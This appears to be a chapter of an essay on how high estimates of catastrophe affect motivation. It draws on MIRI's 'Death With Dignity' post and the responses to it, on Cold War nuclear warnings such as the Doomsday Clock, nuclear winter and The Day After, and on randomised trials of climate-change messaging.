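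## Addressing people who already think catastrophe is likely

Some AI safety researchers already think that catastrophe is much more likely than not. They need a reason to believe that their work can still help, while a minister may need persuading that the danger is real. Kerwin's model of HIV risk implies that raising people's risk estimates is most likely to discourage those whose estimates are already the highest.

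The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a useful case because its leaders have for years considered AI catastrophe very likely and have publicly explained how they responded. For most of its history, MIRI worked on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, is among the best-known people arguing that superintelligent AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

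### The "Death With Dignity" post

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish finds three claims in the post. The first is that humanity is very probably doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. The second is that people should do whatever most increases the log-odds of survival. The third is that they should do this by adopting a mindset Yudkowsky calls dying with dignity.

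Yudkowsky proposed the new goal partly to keep people motivated. If the chance of survival rounds to 0%, it still rounds to 0% when doubled, and few people can work hard for that. He suggested counting each improvement in the log-odds of survival as a gain in dignity, which people can achieve even if everyone dies in the end.

The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. If p is the probability of survival,

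log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)).

Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the change in the probability depends on where it starts.

| Chance of survival | Chance after the odds double | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

On this scale, moving survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving it from 50% to 67%, although the second change would save about 17 times as many lives on average. The scale is useful because small gains can add up. Seven projects that each doubled the odds would raise a 1% chance to 56%. The first would add only one percentage point and the seventh would add 17, but the seventh's gain would depend on the other six. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this, because he expected only a handful of such projects and a lot more bad news.

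For people with a single estimate of the chance of survival, maximizing the log-odds is the same goal as maximizing the probability, since whatever raises one most also raises the other most. The two goals can conflict when people are unsure which estimate is right. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. A project that doubles the odds only in the 1% case raises the overall chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points, while a project that doubles them only in the 50% case raises it by 1.7 points. A researcher who averaged the gains in log-odds would choose the first project, even though it raises the overall chance of survival less.

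*Success without dignity* argues that humanity is probably not at the bottom of this curve and that events could go many different ways, which is when extra effort does the most good. A pessimist can act on this view without accepting it, since even a small chance of being in the middle of the curve can justify some work that would help there.

Yudkowsky worried about the opposite mistake, that people who cannot bear low odds of survival may plan around a convenient assumption, such as a sudden change of heart by every AI company. If a plan needs three such assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, there is less than a 1% chance that all three hold. He wanted people to keep thinking about and planning for the world they believed to be real.

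### Desperate people and reckless plans

A high estimate can also make people reckless rather than careful or fatalistic. Someone who expects everyone to die may think that lying, breaking the law or hurting people is justified if it offers any hope. Yudkowsky devoted much of the post to arguing against this. He wrote that extreme and unethical plans do not work in practice, and that they drive away the people who would need to cooperate if a real opportunity appeared. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity", but in 80 seconds* restates his rule of thumb that if an action is far outside normal behaviour and looks bad to a lot of people, it probably is bad.

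One reader replied that people should break ethical rules for even a tiny improvement in the chance of survival. Others answered that nobody can estimate such tiny effects, and that people often mistake a harmful plan for a slightly helpful one.

Uncertainty about the estimate is another reason for restraint, even for people who seem to have little to lose. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. A rash plan would raise survival from 1% to 2% if the grim view is right, but cut it from 50% to 25% if the hopeful view is right. On average, the plan gains 0.9 percentage points and loses 2.5, so it looks attractive only if the researcher ignores the chance that the grim view is wrong.

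### What was a joke and what MIRI staff believed

The date and the title led many readers to ask how serious Yudkowsky was. His colleague Rob Bensinger replied that, as far as he knew, only the title and the answer to the post's last question were jokes. The question was whether the whole post was an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answered that of course it was. Bensinger said the rest honestly described Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, endorsed the reply.

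Yudkowsky included the joke answer so that readers who might panic could dismiss the message as a joke. It also made the message harder to interpret, and some people spent a long time working out whether he meant it. An adviser who wants to soften a frightening estimate should not leave the audience unsure whether it is real.

Bensinger also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and had not committed itself to staying pessimistic. Much of its research leadership did think the chance of success was very low, but this was not new. In 2014 Soares had reportedly put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico where people seemed willing to cooperate, but later lost that hope.

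It was also false that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. When Bensinger surveyed the staff a year earlier, five researchers answered, estimating the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five therefore gave success a chance of 30% or more. Bensinger warned that the five might not represent the rest of the staff.

The difference matters to anyone addressing these researchers, because going from a 2% chance of success to 30% multiplies the odds by 21. Outsiders would describe both positions as doom. All five estimates of failure are above 63%, the total risk at the turning point in Kerwin's model. If that model described these researchers well, several of them should have begun to see less point in ordinary precautions.

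### Replies to the post

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's aim but found the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. It usually refers to terminally ill people who stop fighting death, which is the attitude Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. Ladish preferred "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely cards would still allow a win, then plays as if one of them will come. The player knows defeat is likely but stays alert until the game ends.

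Ladish thought the two phrases recommended the same strategy and differed only in how they made people feel. This difference mattered to him because a leading alignment researcher had told him they were less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying every plan would fail. Ladish took this as evidence that the problem was real, though he did not know how large it was.

Several commenters thought the card-game comparison could mislead people. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. A researcher who mistakes one idea for the only remaining hope may take terrible risks for it and ruin better opportunities they never noticed. Another commenter imagined a hundred people each pursuing a different long shot and getting in one another's way. Ladish agreed that a few people might respond with dangerous plans, but he thought a shortage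 of good plans was the bigger problem.

Other readers rejected the framing entirely. One wrote that helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, whatever the strategy behind it, and that they would not work as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. This reader was objecting to the effect on motivation and did not dispute Yudkowsky's probability, so evidence that the probability was correct would not have answered the objection.

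Some readers were more worried about mental health. One said the post had brought them to tears and guessed, without survey data, that the idea of certain doom might badly hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers. But another said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts had the problem under control.

These replies show that the same estimate, in the same words, can discourage one committed reader and motivate another. They cannot establish which reaction was more common, because they came from people who chose to comment. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues suggested that people try several attitudes and keep the one that works for them. An adviser can do something similar by stating the estimate once, plainly, and then asking what the listener still thinks is worth doing.

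### Saving for retirement

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, describes people such as Soares as moving towards "a sort of fatalism". Soares told the magazine that there was no longer time to develop sufficient technical safeguards. Tangermann reports in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* that Soares had also stopped saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. Soares is the only person that article names as having stopped, although its headline suggests that this is common.

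Not saving for retirement is a sign of pessimism but only weak evidence of fatalism. Suppose a dollar saved today would be worth four dollars at retirement. Someone who sees a 90% chance of dying in a catastrophe before then can expect only 40 cents from it, so spending the dollar now makes sense. Even if they think their work could lower the risk to 80%, they can expect only 80 cents. Pension contributions don't affect AI risk, so a person can stop making them and still think AI can be made safer.

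How Soares spent his working time is more informative. He lost faith in technical safeguards, concluded that the remaining task was to raise the alarm, and in 2025 published a book with Yudkowsky for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy noted in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that public discussion had largely moved on from extinction but Soares had not.

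### MIRI's move from research to campaigning

MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) recounts these changes, along with a research programme that began in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

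MIRI began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). The dignity post appeared in between, while MIRI was still looking for a plan that might work, so it did not start MIRI's retreat from technical work.

There may have been a lull during those years. MIRI's annual spending fell about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, as it reconsidered its strategy and did less research. It still did some research and held long discussions with other researchers. Spending then recovered slightly, to a projected $5.6 million for 2024, and MIRI expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, mostly because it was building new teams for communications and for technical research on governance. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* reports three new hires in early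 2024.

MIRI says it made the change because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful that the public and governments would listen. Until then, it had thought an international halt would be so hard to enforce that alignment research, though slow, looked more promising. In 2023, an article by Yudkowsky calling for such a halt was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking participants for their p(doom).

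If MIRI's account is right, despair about research was not enough to produce the new campaign. MIRI had lost most of its hope in research by 2020 but switched to policy work only after it saw signs that this approach might work. Even then, it thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, though more likely than any other plan it knew of.

The direction of the change also fits the earlier calculation in which a very high risk from each developer made stopping them all far more useful than stopping one. MIRI's matching goal, set out in its communications strategy (2024), is to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI also makes the smaller request that governments and laboratories prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt development if they later decide to. A listener who thinks a worldwide halt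 is impossible may still be willing to work on the off-switch.

MIRI chose to speak bluntly in its campaign, accepting that some officials might ignore the organization or stop inviting it. One staff member dissented in the strategy update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that laboratories would be easier to influence than governments over the next few years. A commenter feared that MIRI would fail in politics while persuading talented people to abandon technical work. MIRI's loss of hope in research could then discourage people who might have made progress.

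Energy and commitment are also not evidence that an estimate is right. A critic who replied to MIRI's communications strategy put the chance of doom below 20% and complained that MIRI's arguments were informal and yielded almost no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. If the critic is right, MIRI has avoided fatalism but is asking the world to give up far more than the danger justifies.

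### Evidence about morale and departures

MIRI is one organisation, and its staff had unusual advantages: about two years of funding in reserve, colleagues who shared their views, and leaders whose fame helped them reach the public. A junior researcher who loses faith in a technical project may have no campaign to join. MIRI (2025) presented the book and its publicity as only limited evidence that it could succeed at unfamiliar work.

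The public evidence is also biased towards people who kept campaigning. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes their mood in late 2025, after a disappointing OpenAI release and talk of an investment bubble had made their warnings look less urgent. Journalists writing such articles tend to talk to people who still campaign, because those who gave up quietly are harder to find and have less reason to answer.

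Surveys of current researchers can greatly understate how many people lose hope. Suppose that 100 researchers accept a very high estimate, 30 of them lose hope, and 20 of those 30 leave the field. A survey of the 80 who remain would find 10 without hope, or one in eight, compared with three in ten of the original group. A useful study would have to survey people about their estimates and morale before any of them left, then survey the same people again, including those who had left.

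Counting departures would not solve the problem, because people leave for opposite reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and more speculative alignment work was therefore pointless. It also reports that David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives (Fortune, 2026). Colleagues who hear only that a safety researcher has resigned cannot tell whether the person has lost hope, become more hopeful, or decided to fight the same danger from outside.

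## Learning from warnings about nuclear war

During the Cold War, many Americans put the chance of nuclear war far higher than most forecasters now put the chance of AI catastrophe, yet few did anything about it. In surveys from the early 1980s, the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear war in the respondent's lifetime was one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most people seldom worried about the danger. They supported a freeze on nuclear weapons when polled, but they did not write letters, join groups or sign petitions.

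The few who did act thought they could influence some part of the problem, and they worked on that part. Anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could help prevent it, although they did not expect to survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that people could survive a war but not prevent it. Another group, whom researchers called altruistic fatalists, thought nuclear war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and reported little anxiety.

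*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes a study of American high-school students surveyed between 1975 and 1984. Those who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics. Those who thought that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive were less interested and less inclined to take part. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a student could worry a great deal without despairing.

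Scientists and film-makers tried to get the public and its leaders to take the danger of nuclear war more seriously. Their best-known warnings were a symbolic clock, a scientific forecast and a television film.

### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later, it introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents catastrophe. According to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the magazine's Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026, the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been.

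UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the board sets the Clock according to whether people have taken steps against threats to civilisation. In its 2026 statement, the board cited expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation. The Clock's setting therefore partly reflects the board's judgement of what governments have done over the past year.

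The Doomsday Clock's setting is not a probability, because it does not refer to a fixed period and no formula converts seconds into a percentage. In December 1983 the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight, more than twice as far away as in 2026, but this does not show that catastrophe has become twice as likely. The two settings also cover different dangers, since the board now considers AI and climate change as well as nuclear weapons.

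For the same reason, no outcome would show that a Clock setting of 85 seconds was right or wrong, whereas anyone can score a forecast of nuclear war within ten years once the ten years are over. A minister can learn from the Clock that a group of well-informed people think the world is becoming more dangerous, but cannot use it in a calculation like Jones's, which needs a probability.

The Clock's effect on opinion is hard to separate from the effect of events, because the board moves it in response to news that the public has already seen. The early 1980s allow a rough comparison. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, notes that the Clock stood at four minutes to midnight in 1981 and moved to three in December 1983. Powell finds that public fear of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling by late 1983. People were evidently not just following the Clock,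 though their fear might have fallen faster without it.

The Clock's effect on policy raises the same difficulty. A government that signs a treaty after an alarming setting may be reacting to the danger that alarmed the board. To isolate the Clock's influence, researchers could show one randomly chosen group of people or officials both the new setting and the news behind it, show a second group only the news, and compare what the two groups do.

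### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is a forecast with a physical mechanism, so researchers can test parts of it. Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires would send soot into the air. Sunlight would heat the soot, making it rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it could block much of the sunlight for years, cooling the ground and ruining harvests.

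The idea of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars. When the Mariner 9 probe arrived in 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who worked on the mission, saw that the dusty atmosphere was warmer than usual while the surface was much colder. In 1982 the scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war would cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99%.

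Sagan then worked with Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack on a fuller forecast, which the journal *Science* published in December 1983. In their main case, a war with a total explosive force of 5,000 megatons would reduce sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower surface temperatures to about −25°C, killing crops and farm animals.

Sagan publicised the results before the journal published them. On 30 October he described them in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with about 80 million readers, and the next day he presented them at a conference in Washington. His team hired a public relations firm, which commissioned artists' impressions and helped set up a satellite link with Soviet scientists.

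The *Parade* article told readers that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. A box headed "Something you can do" invited them to write to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell remarks on how small this action was next to the danger. The letters would at least go to the two people who could decide, but in terms of the theory described earlier, the article gave readers a great deal of threat and very little efficacy.

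For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) surveyed people in the United States and Britain. Among the Americans, 9.1% claimed significant knowledge of nuclear winter from the 1980s, and 5.2% claimed it from academic studies in the past decade. The British figures were 5.4% and 1.6%. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that Sagan's campaign and the debate around it reached more people than the past decade's research did.

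### A forecast that remains uncertain

In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider challenged the first forecast, using a more detailed model and finding a much milder cooling, which became known as nuclear autumn. This mattered for policy because Sagan had argued for a rough threshold, well below the size of existing arsenals, above which a war would cause a climatic catastrophe. A milder forecast undermines a claim about how many warheads are safe, but it hardly weakens the case for avoiding a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people directly.

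Newer models revived the more severe forecasts. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* reports that cooling would begin within weeks and peak two to three years after the war. A 2022 study that Ingram cites estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. But researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in 2018 that a smaller war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause a global winter.

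Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose as high as 23 kilometres as the sun heated it, and it stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. This is good evidence that sunlight can lift soot, but it does not show how much soot a burning city would produce.

In 2021 the US Congress ordered a review of the science. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) covers four scenarios, from a single explosion to a large exchange. It identifies major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, from the war to its effects on people, and recommends systematic comparisons of the models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the reviewers wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases.

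Errors at each stage multiply, as they do in step-by-step models of AI catastrophe. Suppose the amount of material burned, the share of it that turns into soot and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be half or double the best estimate. The amount of soot in the stratosphere could then be anywhere from one-eighth to eight times the best estimate. The physicists who studied whether the Trinity test would ignite the air could assume the worst about every unknown and still find that it would not. Scientists who do the same for nuclear winter will predict a catastrophe, but they may predict only mild cooling if they assume the best.

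### Deep cuts or a missile shield

Sagan and his colleagues wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their arsenals. The Reagan administration treated the same forecast of nuclear winter as a further reason to develop missile defences. Each conclusion can follow from the science, because a war would start fewer fires if the arsenals were smaller or if a shield stopped most of the missiles.

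The disagreement was about whether either policy would work and how the other side would respond. A shield might lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles, and an agreement to cut arsenals might fail if one side cheated. No one can answer such questions with a climate model. A minister who accepts a severe forecast of nuclear winter or AI catastrophe can use it to support whichever policy they already favoured.

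Ingram says there is strong evidence that warnings of nuclear winter influenced both Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, when they met in 1985 and 1986. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said the scientists' models had been a great stimulus to act. His testimony deserves weight because he was one of the two people who could order the largest cuts in nuclear weapons. But he gave it more than a decade later, when he had good reason to present his policy as a moral response to science. He also had other motives for ending the arms race, including its cost to the Soviet economy.

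### How *The Day After* affected its audience

On 20 November 1983, three weeks after Sagan's article, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about families in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, which made it the most-watched television film ever. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) put the audience at more than 80 million in *Before and after the day after*.

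Supporters and opponents both expected the film to have a dramatic effect. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze thought it would bring them recruits, so they organised viewing parties and set up telephone lines. Conservatives feared mass hysteria. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave many people feeling hopeless and did not address how to prevent a war. His second complaint had some substance, because the filmmakers had left out most of the politics.

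The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak interviewed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Their paper, *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), reports that by the later interviews people thought about nuclear war more, felt less able to help prevent it, rated their chances of survival lower and had less desire to survive. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

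People felt less capable but became more willing to try, which is hard to reconcile with any simple theory of fatalism. The film may have made the danger feel more urgent, and this may have outweighed the loss of confidence. Or people may have found it easy to promise action in an interview.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute partly to the publicity around it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would therefore miss much of the effect. Comparing the same people before and after the film would also capture the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks, such as the arrival of new American missiles in West Germany.

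The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also studied the film's effects. As Fiske summarises their work, viewers became more pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country. The film made less-educated viewers in particular think and worry more about nuclear war. Reading about the subject in newspapers and discussing it with others also made people think about it more. But Feldman and Sigelman found no change in the policies people supported.

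Fiske cites 14 reports on the film, and none of them found an effect on preferences about nuclear policy either. Their samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the interviews took place from minutes to months after the film. One reason may be that 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if the Soviet Union joined it. The extra attention people paid to nuclear war faded within several weeks.

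The studies disagree about whether the film weakened people's belief in their own political influence. Fiske, who had early reports from Schofield and Pavelchak as well as other teams' work, concluded that it had essentially no effect, but Schofield and Pavelchak's later article reports a decline. There is strong evidence that the film did not change people's views on arms control.

Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans nationwide on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views of nuclear weapons and war stayed much the same, but support for Reagan rose, which neither side had predicted. People often rally round a president when they feel the country is in danger, and the film may have had this effect even though its director, Nicholas Meyer, had said it would show Reagan to be a liar.

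The film seems to have prompted much less activism than its supporters hoped. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count the calls, but Fiske found no flood of protest to the White House, Congress or the networks. People did call anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. The film also seems to have caused much less panic than its critics feared, as hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

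Fiske explains these results with a general finding from psychology that people tend to react more strongly in the direction they already lean when they think more about an issue. A television news programme followed two families who had campaigned on opposite sides, and both thought the film opposed nuclear deterrence. The family that supported a freeze welcomed it as a slap in the face for complacent people, while the other dismissed it as propaganda. An adviser who draws more attention to an AI estimate will probably make some listeners more committed to views they already hold, including the view that the country must build AI faster.

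### Whether the film changed Reagan's policy

Even if *The Day After* left public opinion unchanged, it could have mattered by affecting one man. David Craig, a television producer and professor, makes a large claim for the film in his book's title, *Apocalypse Television: How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*. GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) discusses the book.

Reagan watched the film in October 1983, before the public did. He wrote in his diary, and again in his memoirs, that it left him "greatly depressed". This is good evidence that the film alarmed him, but not that it made him more cautious. He concluded that the United States must "have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

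Overpeck found no immediately noticeable change in Reagan's foreign policy after he saw the film. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe because he thought they would push the Soviet Union to negotiate. He also wanted faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield. He had announced that plan in March 1983, so the film cannot have given him the idea. The film seems to have strengthened his commitment to policies he had already chosen, much as it did for other viewers.

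The two countries did not resume talks on limiting nuclear arms for more than a year, and several other events could have changed Reagan's mind. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In early November, Soviet commanders nearly mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for the start of a nuclear attack. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and was much more willing to make concessions than his predecessors. In 1987 he and Reagan agreed to scrap the kind of missiles Reagan had sent to Europe.

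Reagan saw the film only about a month before Able Archer, so the timing of his later decisions cannot show which of the two affected him more. The film may also have helped him picture what a mistake like Able Archer could lead to. The claim that the film helped end the Cold War would be much stronger if records of his meetings showed him citing it when he chose between policies. Without such evidence, Gorbachev's arrival better explains the treaty, because a treaty needed a Soviet leader willing to sign one.

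### An experiment on support for nuclear retaliation

The studies from 1983 had no random assignment, because ABC showed the film to everyone at once. In January 2023, Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ran a randomized experiment. He recruited 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain through an online polling company. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and then spent about a minute looking at two infographics on how many people might starve, while the other half saw nothing.

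All participants then read fictional news reports in which Ukrainian missiles hit targets deep inside Russia, and Russia responded by detonating three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants said how strongly they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia, conventional strikes on Russian forces and strict global sanctions.

| Group | Supported a nuclear strike without the infographics | Supported one after seeing them |
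|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 21.1% (158 of 750) | 17.5% (131 of 750) |
| All Britons | 20.9% (157 of 750) | 18.0% (135 of 750) |
| American Democrats | 24.6% (96 people) | 15.8% (66 people) |
| British Conservatives | 33.3% (38 people) | 22.3% (27 people) |

Ingram describes his results as statistically significant, but the results for each country are weaker than that suggests. If the infographics had no effect, a difference at least as large as the American one would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, and one at least as large as the British one about 15% of the time. With both countries combined, the figure is about 2%, which is reasonable evidence that the information reduced support a little. The report had not been peer reviewed, according to ScienceAlert (2023).

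Ingram emphasises the fall of about a third among supporters of the two governing parties, the Democrats and the Conservatives. In the United States, the number of people who supported a nuclear strike fell by 30 among Democrats but by only 27 overall, so it rose by three among everyone else. The information may have worked only on some people, or the difference between the parties may be partly luck, since comparing enough subgroups will produce some large differences by chance. Another team would need to repeat the experiment to find out.

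Ingram did not measure whether the infographics changed people's estimates of the death toll. But the infographics showed how deadly a nuclear war could be, not how hard it would be to avoid, and as with Covid-19, that kind of bad news should strengthen the case for care. Ingram's participants also faced a specific choice, and they read in the survey that a nuclear strike carried the highest risk of a wider war. Most of them supported an alternative, with 78% of the Americans and 84% of the Britons in favor of a major push for sanctions. Someone who hears only a probability of AI catastrophe is not given a specific choice or an alternative to support.

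The experiment measured what people said about a fictional war minutes after they saw the pictures. A president in such a crisis would also have allies demanding a response and generals warning that restraint would invite another attack. A supporter of deterrence could add that Russia would be more tempted to use nuclear weapons if it knew Western voters opposed retaliation. Ingram's scenario begins after Russia has used them, so his results cannot show whether the same information would make a first strike more or less likely.

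## Learning from warnings about climate change

For decades, scientists have warned that greenhouse gas emissions will warm the planet and bring worse heatwaves, floods and food shortages. Researchers have tested how people respond to such warnings in much larger randomised trials than the one on nuclear winter, and some of these measured effort or donations as well as opinions.

People can believe a warning without supporting policies to deal with it, and can support those policies without giving anything up themselves. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 51,224 people in 60 countries. Among those who saw no climate message, people on the political left rated their belief in climate change at 81 out of 100 on average, and people on the right at 74. Support for climate policies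 averaged 71 on the left and 67 on the right. Yet when people could do tedious work to have real trees planted, both groups earned almost the same number, about five trees per person.

Researchers cannot tell from these levels of belief and support what decades of forecasts achieved, because no comparable population grew up without the forecasts. Seeing the weather change and hearing politicians argue about climate change may also have shaped people's views. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single message, but they cannot reproduce the effect of hearing similar messages for thirty years.

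### Frightening pictures and belief in a just world

Campaigners have often used frightening images to make climate change feel urgent. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of pictures and symbols, which found that such images attracted attention but were generally poor at making people feel personally engaged. *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017) examines how well-known images, such as polar bears, may engage some audiences and put off others. People can feel sorry for a polar bear without seeing how they could help it.

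In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argue that dire warnings can weaken people's belief in climate change. They suggest that many people need to see the world as just and orderly. A forecast of terrible suffering threatens that view, so they protect it by doubting the forecast, which leaves them less willing to act on climate change.

The first experiment involved 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students read a news article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire* reports that students who read about solutions were more open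 to believing in global warming.

Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences before answering questions about their scepticism. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others unscrambled sentences in which justice often does not prevail. Feinberg and Willer concluded that both experiments supported their theory.

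These experiments were very small. With 45 people in two groups, researchers would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about three times in five, and small experiments that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. Feinberg and Willer later joined a project to repeat the work. The resulting paper, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), calls the original studies underpowered. It also describes the original finding more narrowly: among people who strongly believed in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when the problem seemed unsolvable but reduced it when the problem seemed solvable. Even if the finding is right, it supports including solutions in a warning rather than hiding the danger.

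### A gloomy message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial, which tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The comparison group read a short, unrelated passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues used data from the same trial.

One message combined scientific findings with frightening images, in a style the researchers called "doom and gloom". It told participants that if they worried mostly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The journalist David Wallace-Wells had used almost the same words in a famous article.

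The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. They agreed to share a practical tip, that eating meat and dairy at only one meal a day could cut emissions from food by 60%. Someone who thought nothing would help would have little reason to share this, so the increase does not look like fatalism.

To measure action that required effort, the researchers gave participants pages of 60 numbers and asked them to mark every number with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one real tree, up to eight, and participants could stop whenever they liked. People who had read the gloomy message completed fewer pages than those who had read Dickens.

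Some of the more hopeful exercises also reduced tree planting. In one, participants wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult, describing what they were doing to protect the planet. In another, they read about successful collective action, such as the restoration of the ozone layer.

| Outcome | Gloomy message | Letter to a child | Examples of successful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear change | Rose on left and right | Rose on left and right |
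| Support for climate policies | Fell on the right, no clear change on the left | Rose on left and right | Rose on left and right |
| Trees planted | Fell on left and right | Fell on left and right | Fell on the right, no clear change on the left |

Lack of time may explain much of this. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, whereas participants had to spend only ten seconds on the Dickens passage. The tree-planting task came last, and people who had written a letter may have wanted to finish by then. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, some of the reductions remained, but five messages now seemed to increase tree planting.

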